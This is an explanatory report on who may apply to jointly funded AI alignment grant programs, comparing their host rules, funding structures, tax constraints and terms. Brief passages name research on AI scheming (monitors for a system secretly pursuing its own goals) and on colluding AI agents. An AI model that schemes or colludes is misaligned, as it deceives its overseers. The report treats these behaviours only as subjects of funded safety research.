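# Who can apply to jointly funded AI alignment grant programs, and from where

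## Jointly funded alignment programs and their entry rules

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend and stay under human control. Some of this work tries to build systems that never attempt a harmful action. Other work, often called AI control, assumes that a system might attempt one and looks for ways to stop it. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that no single discipline will be enough and hopes for contributions from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. Whether people in those fields can get funding depends partly on grant programs' eligibility rules.

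Some of that money comes from co-funded programs, which have two or more separate funders, such as a government agency and a foundation, or several AI companies and a few philanthropists. The lead funder issues the call and runs the applications and the review. A single funder can still outspend a joint program. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in the field, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That grant is larger than the whole budget of the first program described below.

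The most obvious reason funders pool money is that the field has too little of it. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment under-resourced in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government's July 2025 press release for a UK-led fund called the Alignment Project. Partners also bring resources that a grant office usually lacks. Amazon Web Services offered the fund up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital. Having more funders can also broaden eligibility. The institute's own Challenge Fund, described in its *Grants*, invited researchers at universities and nonprofits. The Alignment Project also accepts companies because some of its partners are willing to fund them.

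### The main programs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy (as it was then called) and its close partner, the foundation Good Ventures. In NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the three funders offered $20 million over two years, for about nine awards a year. They wanted machine-learning systems with rigorous evidence of their safety. NSF used the term "safety" where others use "alignment", but one of the failures it wanted to prevent, a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", is close to the alignment problem. NSF made the award decisions itself, while the other two funders observed the review.

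The Alignment Project started on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The AI Security Institute leads it, and the first partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute joined later. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million. Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, and each funder could judge proposals by its own criteria.

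The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023, has over $10 million in total funding, and has paid out two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists its backers as the four companies that founded the Forum, an industry body (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Much of the fund's research agenda concerns tests for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, which is safety research but only partly alignment research in the sense used here. The fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call for work on AI systems that act on their own, is closer to alignment research because its topics include ways for people to oversee increasingly autonomous systems.

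In that call, the fund also promised applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not rule out an award. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at the time. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the money directly since then. The promise may well hold, but the companies themselves set up the Forum, which is now responsible for keeping it.

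In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The call covers research on what goes wrong when many AI agents with different owners interact, for instance when they collude. Under the terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, researchers anywhere could apply, but only a nonprofit institution could lead a project and receive the money. Independent researchers, who have no employer that could take the grant, could submit a proposal but then had to find a nonprofit to manage the award.

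AI Forge is the one program here whose joint funding is doubtful. NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked universities to put themselves forward for it by 22 June 2026. It funds university research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and hardening them against attack, with a focus on national security. The first two subjects are clearly part of alignment research, but the listed sponsors all belong to the US government. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes what AI companies could gain from taking part but doesn't mention any money from them. This report counts the program as jointly funded because more than one agency sponsors it, though a stricter reader could leave it out. Its entry rules are the narrowest of the five programs. Only US universities and military academies may apply, and the project's leader must be a US citizen or permanent resident, according to *About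 AI Forge* by GovSignals, the contractor that runs the program's online platform.

| | SLES | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent safety call | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | NSF, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Good Ventures | UK AI Security Institute and 15 partners from government, industry and philanthropy | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; three foundations; Jaan Tallinn | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org | DARPA, NSF and other US government sponsors |
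| Total money | $20 million | Over £15 million at launch; over £27 million awarded | Over $10 million | Up to $10 million | No total stated |
| Who may apply | Universities and colleges; research and education nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits, companies | Academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers, "mission-driven" companies | Universities and nonprofits; independent researchers with a nonprofit sponsor | Universities and military academies |
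| Countries covered | United States | Any, subject to checks | No limit stated in the 2024 calls | Any, if the host has charitable status or its equivalent | United States |
| Grant range | Up to $800,000, or $800,001 to $1.5 million | £50,000 to £1 million, possibly more | Up to $500,000 or $600,000, depending on the call | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle |
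| Duration | Up to 3 or 4 years | 6 to 24 months recommended; 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly | One year or less | 1 to 2 years | 12 months |
| Status, December 2026 | Ended; last deadline January 2024 | Closed; no similar program likely in 2026 | Two rounds paid; remainder kept for narrowly scoped projects | Closed 8 August 2026; decisions due autumn 2026 | First cycle closed; research challenges for the second published |
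| Terms from | NSF | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Fund | Cooperative AI Foundation | GovSignals |

### Rules and criteria

An eligibility rule is a condition an applicant must meet before the funder considers the proposal's merit. The funder then uses selection criteria to compare the eligible proposals. SLES had an eligibility rule requiring a US host, which a mediocre proposal from Ohio would have met and a first-rate one from the University of Toronto would not. Originality is a selection criterion in the Alignment Project, so reviewers have to weigh it and can disagree.

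The difference matters for anyone trying to work out who enters the field. A funder can count the proposals its reviewers rejected, but it can't easily count the people who read the eligibility rules and decided not to apply. A low rejection rate may therefore only mean that the rules had already kept people from applying.

In practice, funders' eligibility rules and review criteria overlap. The AI Safety Fund made a focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, a condition of eligibility, and its evaluators also scored that focus under "relevance". For its larger grants, NSF returned proposals without review if they had no plan to experiment on an actual system, and reviewers judged the quality of the plans in the remaining proposals.

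### One application, from call to payment

In a hypothetical case, a cognitive scientist with a postdoctoral contract at a university in Nairobi applies to the first round of the Alignment Project. She wants £200,000 for nine months' work on how people misread what an AI system is trying to do. Six things could stop her from getting a grant: her host, her standing as lead applicant, her country, the project's scope, its merit, and the terms of the grant.

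The *host* organization is the legal entity that signs the grant agreement and receives the money. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a university qualifies as a host if its own country's research funding agency could fund it. Nonprofits and companies have parallel definitions. Applicants who cannot confirm that their host meets one of these definitions do not reach the form that asks about the research. The host must also pass the institute's due diligence checks on its legal registration, finances and risk of fraud, or the application ends. A scientist working alone needs the institute to pair her with a willing host, which it decides case by case.

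A researcher must also qualify as *lead applicant*, the person responsible for the project (NSF's term is principal investigator). The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires that person to have an employment contract with the host for the whole length of the grant. A researcher with six months left cannot lead a nine-month project unless the university extends her contract, but she could collaborate on one led by a colleague with a longer contract. Most PhD students cannot lead either, since universities do not usually employ them. In SLES, NSF limited each researcher to one proposal per deadline and barred employees of the two philanthropic partners from taking part.

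The researcher's country does not count against her here, because the institute accepts researchers based anywhere if they pass its checks, including one for money laundering. A Nairobi university could not have submitted the proposal to SLES. It would also be ineligible for AI Forge, and even if she moved to an American campus, she could lead a project there only if she were a US citizen or permanent resident.

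Applicants next submit an expression of interest, a short first application with 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers check whether the project is within scope. The AI Security Institute encourages people who are unsure about this to apply and let it decide, which helps applicants from outside the field, who are the least likely to know what it covers. NSF was stricter and named classes of work it would not fund, including research on securing AI systems against attackers, a subject AI Forge now lists among its priorities.

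Assessing merit takes up most of the application process. The institute judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's capacity to deliver, and an application must pass on all five. A research sponsor from the institute helps shortlisted applicants improve their proposals over three or four weeks but takes no part in the decision. A separate panel assesses the full application, and individual funders may score it again by their own standards. The published timetable put decisions eight to ten weeks after the deadline of 10 September 2025. NSF aimed to decide in six months, and three to ten outside experts usually read each proposal.

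An applicant who wins a grant can still lose it if her university doesn't accept the terms. The university has two weeks to sign an agreement that the AI Security Institute describes as typically not negotiable. The institute then pays monthly in arrears, and only after the project has filed its progress reports. On a £200,000 grant over nine months, the university has to find roughly £22,000 a month before the institute reimburses it. In *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the institute promises to cover all eligible costs, but it pays in pounds, so a Kenyan host would also carry the exchange-rate risk. A large research university may barely notice these terms, but a small one might decline the grant, and applicants would not learn of this risk from the eligibility rules. In exceptional cases the institute will make one payment in advance, which the applicant would have to arrange before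 the university signs.

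## Deciding whose rules govern the shared money

Funders planning a shared program must decide who will sign the grants before they can say who may apply. In a pooled fund, the partners give their money to one funder, which awards it under its own rules. In a coalition fund, they share an application process, but each funder may apply its own criteria and terms. SLES was a pooled fund, and the Alignment Project is a coalition fund.

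The choice between a pooled fund and a coalition fund largely determines who is eligible. A researcher who applies to a pooled fund has to satisfy the lead funder, even if another partner would have paid her. In a coalition fund, she has to pass the checks that all the funders share, and then needs only one partner that is able and willing to pay.

### SLES as a pooled fund

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which NSF would regrant to researchers through SLES. If the two philanthropies gave nothing else, they supplied a quarter of the program's $20 million.

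In return, NSF gave them access to the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, though it gave them no vote. It also promised to pass on the grantees' annual and final reports.

NSF's ban on the philanthropies' employees covered even unpaid collaboration and letters of support. NSF gave no reason, but presumably it did not want people who could read every rival proposal to help one of them. The ban mainly hurt applicants new to the field, who could not ask people at one of its largest funders to vouch for them.

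Once NSF had the donated money, its own rules applied to all of it. Grantees accepted NSF's general grant conditions and came under the Build America, Buy America Act, which requires any iron or steel used in a project to come from US producers. That rule will rarely affect a machine-learning lab, but a private donor making its own grants would have had no reason to impose it. NSF's US-only list of eligible applicants also applied, with no exception for the donated share.

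### What a donor may ask of NSF

Open Philanthropy could not have required NSF to reserve its $5 million gift for researchers in Toronto. The law that created NSF lets the agency use donated money only if the donor attaches no restriction beyond furthering the agency's general purposes. NSF tells potential donors that it will treat their money as an unconditional gift. It can also refuse a donation, and generally does when the donor does business with NSF or hopes to.

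Donors can still influence a program before they give to it. Under NSF's current process, a prospective partner signs a memorandum of intent, then works out with the agency what the program will focus on, how it will run and how closely the partner wants to be involved. A donor can help choose the subject and then make an unrestricted gift to a program it already likes. The steps may have differed in 2023, but SLES dealt with a subject that Open Philanthropy already funded, and NSF described the program as building on the "joint goals" of the three funders.

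The restriction of SLES to US hosts looks like a policy NSF applies to its programs, because the law alone does not explain it. Elsewhere, the same statute, as published on govinfo, refers to NSF's authority to make contracts and other arrangements with organizations and individuals in foreign countries. A donor who wanted foreign applicants would have had to persuade NSF to write a different eligibility list before the call opened.

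### A partner that pays half

Perhaps SLES kept NSF's list only because the philanthropies paid a minority share and passed it all through NSF. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023) is a harder test, because the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, agreed to pay half the cost of up to two institutes for AI in astronomy and to make its own grants. Each institute would receive two awards of up to $10 million, one from NSF under its standard conditions and one from Simons under its own terms, reporting requirements and overhead policy. Applicants had to draw up two budgets that did not overlap.

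The list of eligible applicants in that call matches the one in SLES word for word. Simons kept control of the terms for its half of the money, but applicants for either half had to be eligible under NSF's list.

If every project needs money from both funders, as the astronomy institutes did, the program is open only to hosts that both can pay. For those institutes, a longer list of hosts that Simons could pay would not have made anyone else eligible. If either funder can pay for a whole project alone, the program can open to hosts on either funder's list. In a pooled fund, only the lead funder's list determines which hosts are eligible.

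The same call had two corporate donors, Intel and Capital One, which NSF treated differently from the philanthropies in SLES. Both made what NSF called unrestricted donations toward the institutes. Capital One's money went toward a theme called "Strengthening AI", whose institutes all had to work on alignment with human intentions, among other goals. The companies could not observe the review. Afterward, NSF could show them the proposals it was considering and take their views into account, but NSF made the final decision.

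A company that helped pay for an institute also gained a free license to use the resulting inventions in its products. So a gift can be legally unrestricted and still change the terms for the researchers who receive it. However, NSF let applicants to Capital One's theme submit a one-sentence statement that they would decline an award containing a particular partner's money.

### The Alignment Project as a coalition fund

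All applicants to the Alignment Project used one online portal, which belongs to the AI Security Institute's parent department. The institute held every host to the same eligibility statement. Applicants also had to provide any information the institute and its partners needed for due diligence, and any of these funders could remove an application if unsatisfied with the answers. The institute did not name the funders that intended to score full proposals themselves, or publish the criteria those funders would use.

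The shared statement sets the outer limit on who can apply. It covered companies, which only some of the partners would fund, so it worked like a combined list of every type of applicant that at least one funder would accept.

When applicants asked whether they would need permission to publish, the AI Security Institute replied that this would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, since investors may have commercial concerns that a government grantmaker does not. A researcher could therefore apply without knowing which publication rules she would have to follow. The eligibility statement also did not bar the funders' employees from applying, although NSF had barred them in SLES. The institute promised only to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onward.

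#### CIFAR's four projects

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the research program of Canada's AI Safety Institute. When the call opened, Davidson (2025) announced in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that the AI Safety Institute would contribute up to $1 million through CIFAR, specifically for Canadian research. A donor to NSF cannot attach that kind of condition.

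CIFAR funded four projects in the first round. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second, plus computing resources and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). At the University of Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, is studying how models learn by using simulated physics data, where researchers know the true answer. At the University of Alberta, Linglong Kong is asking whether developers can rely on corrective training to remove bad behavior, and Bei Jiang is estimating the rates of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them.

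CIFAR presumably fixed the amount and let the researchers plan around it, since four such different projects are unlikely to have cost the same. The first year comes to $660,000. Extending all four projects would bring the total to $1.32 million, more than CIFAR committed. The remaining $340,000 would pay for a second year of two projects, so the four researchers are in effect competing for extensions unless CIFAR finds more money or extends some projects at a lower rate.

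Three of the four (Jin, Kong and Jiang) hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs through a program that CIFAR runs. Four is a small sample, and the overlap may reflect how many of the country's best machine-learning researchers hold such chairs. It is also consistent with a funder choosing people it already knows, which is a risk whenever one partner selects from a shared pool.

Canadian applicants did not depend entirely on CIFAR. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appears as a grantee in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* but is not one of CIFAR's four.

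#### OpenAI's contribution

OpenAI behaved more like a donor to a pooled fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the £27 million total. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that also belongs to the coalition, helps administer the grant. OpenAI says that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The money paid for more of the proposals that had already passed expert review.

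The dates make this plausible. The call closed in September 2025, and the pledge and the first awards both appeared in February 2026, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then the AI Security Institute had long since published its research priorities and selection criteria. Still, the assurance comes from OpenAI, and the coalition's rules would have let the company score proposals if it had joined in time. Anthropic was a partner from the start, so it had that right throughout.

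OpenAI also had a reason not to pick the projects itself, because doing so would have made the research less independent. It says it wants independent researchers to pursue ideas that may not fit any company's plans and that would still matter if today's main methods fail.

OpenAI does not explain why it needed an intermediary. A common reason is that a donor's own requirements don't fit US federal funding rules. Leaders from 27 philanthropic organizations met NSF officials in September 2025, and participants favored intermediaries in such cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*. The donor can then keep its reporting arrangements but has to coordinate with one more organization. OpenAI was giving to a British fund, but a company paying into a British government program could face much the same problem.

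### Tax law and American foundations

A coalition partner that pays researchers directly has to follow the law on its own spending. For a US private foundation, typically a charity funded by one family or company, the main constraint is section 4945 of the tax code. This section taxes a foundation's grant to an organization unless the recipient is a public charity or the foundation takes "expenditure responsibility" for the grant. The tax starts at 20 percent of the grant.

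Many foreign universities have never asked the IRS to recognize them as public charities. A foundation can still fund them if it makes an equivalency determination, which the Federal Register (2015) describes as a good-faith finding that the foreign organization is equivalent to a US public charity or to certain operating foundations. The IRS notes that foundations also make these determinations because they want foreign grants to count toward the minimum amount they must distribute each year.

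The alternative is expenditure responsibility, which the IRS defines in *Grants by private foundations*. The foundation must make all reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money only on the agreed purpose. It must also get full reports from the grantee and send detailed reports to the IRS.

An equivalency determination can be slow and difficult because the foundation must collect so much information before it pays, as the Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* explains. Grantmakers therefore often choose expenditure responsibility, which requires the grantee to keep the money in a separate account and report until it has spent all of it. This can take several years. With either route, much of the effort is the same for a small grant as for a large one, so small grants require more work relative to their size.

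Some public universities abroad may be easier to fund. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a grant to an instrumentality of a foreign government, meaning a body that acts as an arm of the state, does not trigger expenditure responsibility. Whether a state university qualifies depends on its legal relationship with its government, so the foundation may need a lawyer to find out.

Grants to individuals raise a separate problem. *Reminder*, an accounting firm's bulletin by Runfola and Ali, lists individuals among the recipients a foundation may fund only if it takes steps the IRS requires. For research grants, the important step comes under section 4945(g), which requires the IRS to approve a foundation's procedure for choosing individuals before the foundation pays them to travel, study or produce a particular piece of work. The approval covers the procedure and not each recipient,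 so a foundation with an established fellowship program probably has it already, but one that has only funded universities does not. It is easier for such a foundation to find the independent researcher a host organization and make the grant to the host.

These rules allow grants to a recipient in Nairobi or to a person working alone, but make them slower and more expensive than a grant to a university in Ohio. The rules apply only to private foundations, so a government agency or a company spending its own money is subject to other laws.

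A foundation that gives to NSF avoids nearly all of this work, because for these purposes a gift to a federal agency counts much like a gift to a public charity. This gives foundations a practical reason to pool their money that is unrelated to the quality of researchers' ideas.

### The same proposal from Boston, Toronto and Nairobi

Suppose the Nairobi scientist submits the £200,000, nine-month proposal jointly with cognitive scientists at universities in Boston and Toronto. All three have contracts that outlast the project, and the subject is within scope.

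In SLES, only the Boston scientist can apply. She competes for the whole $20 million, and if she wins, she gets one award on NSF's terms. The other two have no access to the donors' $5 million either. Even if Open Philanthropy's staff liked the Toronto proposal, they could not direct the donation to it and would have to recommend a grant outside the program. The Simons arrangement gives the same result, except that a successful Boston team would have two awards to manage.

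All three can enter the Alignment Project through the same form. After that, their prospects depend partly on who can pay them:

- **Boston:** If an American foundation likes the proposal, it can pay the university as a public charity, with no foreign-grant paperwork. A funder from another country could pay as well.
- **Toronto:** This scientist has a potential funder that the others lack, because CIFAR's money is only for Canadian research. But $165,000 is about £90,000, assuming CIFAR means Canadian dollars, and that is less than half of her budget. She would have to shrink the project or hope that another partner took it on.
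- **Nairobi:** No Kenyan funder belongs to the coalition. The AI Security Institute could pay, but it recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, so she might have to shorten hers. An American foundation would first have to establish whether her university counts as an arm of the Kenyan government. If not, it would need an equivalency determination or would have to take expenditure responsibility.

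A foundation that liked the Boston and Nairobi proposals equally would find the Boston one less work to fund. The Nairobi scientist is eligible but may therefore have fewer funders willing to support her. She is still better off than under SLES, where she has no chance.

### The price of each arrangement

The pooled fund is easier for applicants to understand. An American researcher could read one call and learn whether she was eligible, who would decide and which conditions she would have to accept. A Canadian could learn just as quickly that she was ineligible, which at least saved her from writing a proposal. But the fund then missed out on her idea, however good it was and however much one of the donors might have wanted it.

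Donors take on some risk as well. At the meeting with NSF, participants reported that foundation boards hesitate to join when the government cannot guarantee its share from one budget cycle to the next. They also said preliminary agreements took months to finalize, although NSF now says partners can generally sign its standard memorandum in less than a month.

In a coalition fund, two successful applicants with equally good proposals can receive different amounts, for different periods, under different publication rules, because different funders chose them. They may not have known this when they applied. Davidson announced that part of the money was reserved for Canadians, but gave only one limit for a project, £1 million. A Toronto applicant who planned around that figure and ended up with CIFAR would have had to cut her project drastically. The funders could prevent much of this by publishing,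 before the deadline, which applicants each of them can fund, how much they can give and on what conditions.

Pooled funds can also be open to a wide range of applicants. The AI Safety Fund is pooled, yet it accepts independent researchers, and its 2024 calls stated no limit on countries. Private organizations have run it from the start, so it did not inherit a government agency's list of eligible applicants. Partners who want a single set of rules and a wide range of applicants can choose a lead funder whose rules are already broad. For Open Philanthropy, that would have meant giving up NSF's peer review and the roughly $15 million of public money that NSF planned to spend alongside Open Philanthropy's contribution.

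## Choosing which organizations may apply

NSF accepted SLES proposals from accredited US colleges and universities, including two-year community colleges. US nonprofits outside academia could also apply if they had a direct connection to education or research. NSF's examples were museums, observatories, research laboratories and professional societies. An independent nonprofit alignment lab in Berkeley could therefore have applied in its own name, although people sometimes describe SLES as open only to US academics.

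Companies could not submit proposals to SLES or lead its projects, but their employees, such as engineers at an AI company, could advise a project without pay. NSF's sample list of project personnel includes a fictional employee of "DEF Corporation" as an unpaid collaborator.

NSF probably didn't write this list with AI in mind. It used the same wording in its call for AI institutes, and the list includes observatories, which are more relevant to astronomy than to alignment. The examples end with "similar organizations", which left NSF some room to decide whether a newer kind of nonprofit qualified.

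### How the Alignment Project defined a host

The AI Security Institute treated a host as academic if the research agency in the host's own country could fund it, so the institute didn't have to decide what counts as a university in each country. But research agencies also fund bodies that few people would call academic. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder and a member of the coalition, offered money in a 2024 clean-energy call to independent research organizations with enough in-house capacity to lead research, according to its *Ayrton FAQs* (2024). Taken literally, the institute's definition makes such an organization an academic institution even if it has never taught students. An American observatory would also count, because NSF can fund one.

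The AI Security Institute required nonprofits to be legal entities that operate for a collective, public or social benefit and have registered as such in their own country. They didn't have to do research to meet this definition. Companies only had to be primarily commercial. The person applying needed authority to start the process on the host organization's behalf, but the host's other approvals could come later.

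NSF and UKRI required nonprofits to have a research role to be eligible, whereas the institute had reviewers judge whether the team could carry out the project. A two-year-old lab with a strong proposal is better off under the institute's approach, because reviewers can weigh its ideas against its limited track record. Under an eligibility rule, an official may decide that the lab isn't a research organization before anyone considers its ideas.

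Neither funder limited how many proposals one host could submit. A large university did not have to choose among its own researchers.

### Grants, equity and the subsidy limit

The AI Security Institute warned companies that they might face extra checks. Universities and nonprofits typically received grants, but a company might instead receive venture capital, in which an investor buys a share of the company (equity). A company deciding whether to apply did not know how large a share it would have to sell or when an offer might come, though the institute promised details about timing later.

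Equity suits some kinds of alignment research better than others because investors need the company to become more valuable. A start-up that sells monitoring software to banks can offer that prospect, but one that wants to prove theorems about honest AI systems probably can't, even if reviewers rate its proposal highly. The institute described the investment as a way to speed up "commercial alignment solutions". A company with no planned product was eligible, but it may have had few partners willing to pay for its work.

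Some companies could presumably get grants, because the institute also set a limit on their past public funding. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a UK law on public support for businesses, an applicant that counts as an "enterprise" may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in "minimal financial assistance" (the Act's term for small subsidies) over the past three fiscal years.

An organization may count as an enterprise if it offers goods or services on a market. The limit generally does not apply to universities or nonprofits, but the institute cited a research body that sells AI models as a possible enterprise. A university that does basic research and sells nothing is not an enterprise. An alignment charity that sells safety tests to AI developers would be wise to check whether it counts as one, however it is registered.

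For example, a start-up that received £200,000 of this assistance in one year and £150,000 in the next may be ineligible because its total is £350,000. But a university that received £50 million in research grants over the same period could still apply.

The institute's explanation covers only money the applicant has already received. If the new grant also counts, as one would expect under a cap on total assistance, a company that has already received £100,000 could take only £215,000 more, far below the £1 million the fund offered. Private investment should not count toward the cap, since the Act concerns public money, and this may be one reason the institute pointed companies toward equity.

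The institute's terms on intellectual property could also discourage companies from applying. Recipients own what they develop, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others. A company whose only asset is a new monitoring method might object to that, though a university may not.

### The effect of adding partners

The Alignment Project, backed by a coalition of funders, accepted only one type of host organization that the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund did not, namely companies. The institute ran the Challenge Fund alone, opening it on 5 March 2025, less than five months before the Alignment Project, and used much the same procedure in both. Universities and nonprofits in the UK or abroad could apply to the Challenge Fund for £50,000 to £200,000. They remained eligible under the Alignment Project, which raised the usual maximum to £1 million.

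The institute (AISI) may not have needed partners even to fund companies. Its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), written for an earlier scheme on the risks AI poses to society's systems, lists industry labs, academia and civil society among the places where the scheme would look for expertise. If companies could receive those grants, AISI already had the power to fund them and chose not to in the Challenge Fund.

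Some of the coalition's members have restricted companies' role in their other grant programs. UKRI let companies join its clean-energy call only as project partners and expected them to contribute resources, though it might cover minor costs such as travel. Schmidt Sciences limits grants in its own program on trustworthy AI to organizations with US charitable status, known as 501(c)(3), or an equivalent. Companies can take part as partners of a university or nonprofit, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Alignment Project is probably open to companies because of its private investors.

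The multi-agent safety call excludes companies as hosts, even though one of its funders, Google DeepMind, is a company. Schmidt Sciences manages the call and has the same charitable-status rule for its own program. The Cooperative AI Foundation also lists "philanthropic fit" among the selection criteria, which means that a project should address a problem commercial interests are unlikely to solve by themselves. A company with a promising product would struggle to meet that criterion even if it found a university to lead the project.

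### The AI Safety Fund's rules and grantees

The AI Safety Fund also accepted companies, but only "for-profit mission-driven entities". The fund's *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) and its call on AI agents both use the phrase without defining it, so an ordinary start-up would have had to guess whether it qualified. A summary of the agent call on the listings site fundsforNGOs refers to "social enterprises", which suggests businesses with a public purpose.

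Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign the grant agreement. The AI Safety Fund linked to a template of the agreement in its calls, so a small organization could have a lawyer check it for unacceptable clauses before writing a proposal.

In 2025 the fund announced 11 grantees, which had received more than $5 million in total. It had more than 100 proposals to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists four universities (Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Toronto) and seven other organizations (Apollo Research, FAR.AI, SecureBio, FutureHouse, Faculty AI, Nemesys Insights and the Institute for Decentralized AI).

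Several of the 11 projects examine whether AI could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Three others are alignment projects, two of them outside universities. Apollo Research is building monitors for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. These "black box" monitors work without access to the system's internals. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight of networks of agents, and the Toronto team is studying how sanctions regulate groups of language models.

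Under NSF's rules on types of host, four of the seven could probably have submitted to SLES as research organizations if their projects had been in scope. FAR.AI, SecureBio and FutureHouse are US nonprofits, as is the Cosmos Institute, the parent of the Institute for Decentralized AI. Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights are companies and could not have submitted. Apollo Research is based in London, so SLES would have excluded it whatever its legal form.

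### Four hard cases

A US alignment nonprofit with no university tie qualifies most easily. It could apply to SLES if its work was research, to the Alignment Project because it is a registered 501(c)(3), and to the AI Safety Fund as a nonprofit. If it mainly campaigned for AI regulation, NSF might have rejected its application. It would still meet the AI Security Institute's definition of a host, and reviewers would then decide whether it could do the research.

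A *university spin-off* is usually a company, so it could not submit to SLES. The AI Security Institute confirmed that spin-offs could apply to the Alignment Project, where they might be offered equity investment and might come under the subsidy limit. If the founder still had a university post that would last as long as the project, she could avoid both by having the university apply instead and receive an ordinary grant. She could then do the same research without selling part of her company, but the university would control the money. At the AI Safety Fund, the spin-off would have to argue that it was mission-driven.

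A new charity without accounts can meet the institute's definition on the day it registers. It may still fail due diligence, which includes a financial assessment and a check with Spotlight, a UK government tool for vetting grant applicants. The institute's guidance sets no minimum age or income and doesn't explain how such a charity could show that it is stable. A commitment from an existing donor might help.

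The timing of the checks also affects what applicants learn and when. The institute makes its first checks before it reviews the quality of the proposal, and it gives no individual feedback to applicants it doesn't shortlist, so a rejected charity may never find out whether the problem was its finances or its idea. NSF judged SLES proposals on merit first, then passed those it wanted to fund to its grants staff, who reviewed the business and financial side. Under that system a charity would at least receive comments on its research. But NSF warned that new grantees could wait longer than its usual six months, so the charity might discover a financial obstacle very late.

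Some projects don't need their own accounts because they use a *fiscal sponsor*, a charity that receives and manages money for a project with no legal entity. Ashgro, which sponsors AI safety projects, describes setting up a charity as complex, expensive and often not worth it for small or short projects. It typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, or £10,000 to £20,000 on a £200,000 grant.

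In the Alignment Project, the sponsor would be the host, so it would sign the agreement, employ the lead researcher and bear the risk if a collaborator failed to deliver. It would also need enough cash to pay the project's bills until the institute reimbursed it. A sponsor already hosting a dozen such projects might reasonably refuse a large one.

It is less clear whether a fiscal sponsor could have applied to SLES. Sponsors are nonprofits, but NSF would have had to decide whether running payroll and accounts for researchers gave them a direct connection to research. The multi-agent call explicitly allows fiscal sponsors, but Schmidt Sciences caps overhead at 10% on the projects it funds. If Schmidt Sciences counts the sponsor's fee as overhead, a 10% fee would use up the whole allowance.

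### The case for restricting hosts

Funders have good reasons to prefer established institutions. The AI Security Institute pays for staff time only if the host has a full audit trail for it, and most universities already have an office that keeps such records. NSF requires annual reports, a final report and a public summary of the results. If the reports don't arrive, NSF delays further payments and any new proposals from the same researchers. A university that expects to apply every year therefore has a much stronger reason to comply than a start-up that may close next year.

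A funder can protect its money without excluding whole types of organization. The AI Security Institute pays in arrears, so it loses relatively little if a host organization fails, though this favors organizations with enough cash to cover their costs until they are paid.

Another argument for universities is that they train students. NSF expects the institutions it supports to train future scientists and engineers, and it wanted SLES to create a community of researchers. It required grantees to attend an annual meeting and encouraged their students and postdocs to come. A grant to a professor may therefore produce both a paper and a graduate who goes on to work in alignment, while a company could write an equally good paper without training anyone.

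I find this argument more convincing for SLES than for the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute will pay PhD students for work on a funded project, but not for a full four-year PhD. It also won't pay for training, because it expects teams to have the skills they need. NSF accepted research nonprofits with no students of their own, so even SLES did not require applicants to teach.

The usual reply to both arguments is that much of the field's expertise is outside universities. The AI Safety Fund's 2025 cohort supports this, since seven of the 11 winners were from outside universities. The $36 million grant to Redwood Research also suggests that a major funder trusts at least one independent nonprofit with a lot of work.

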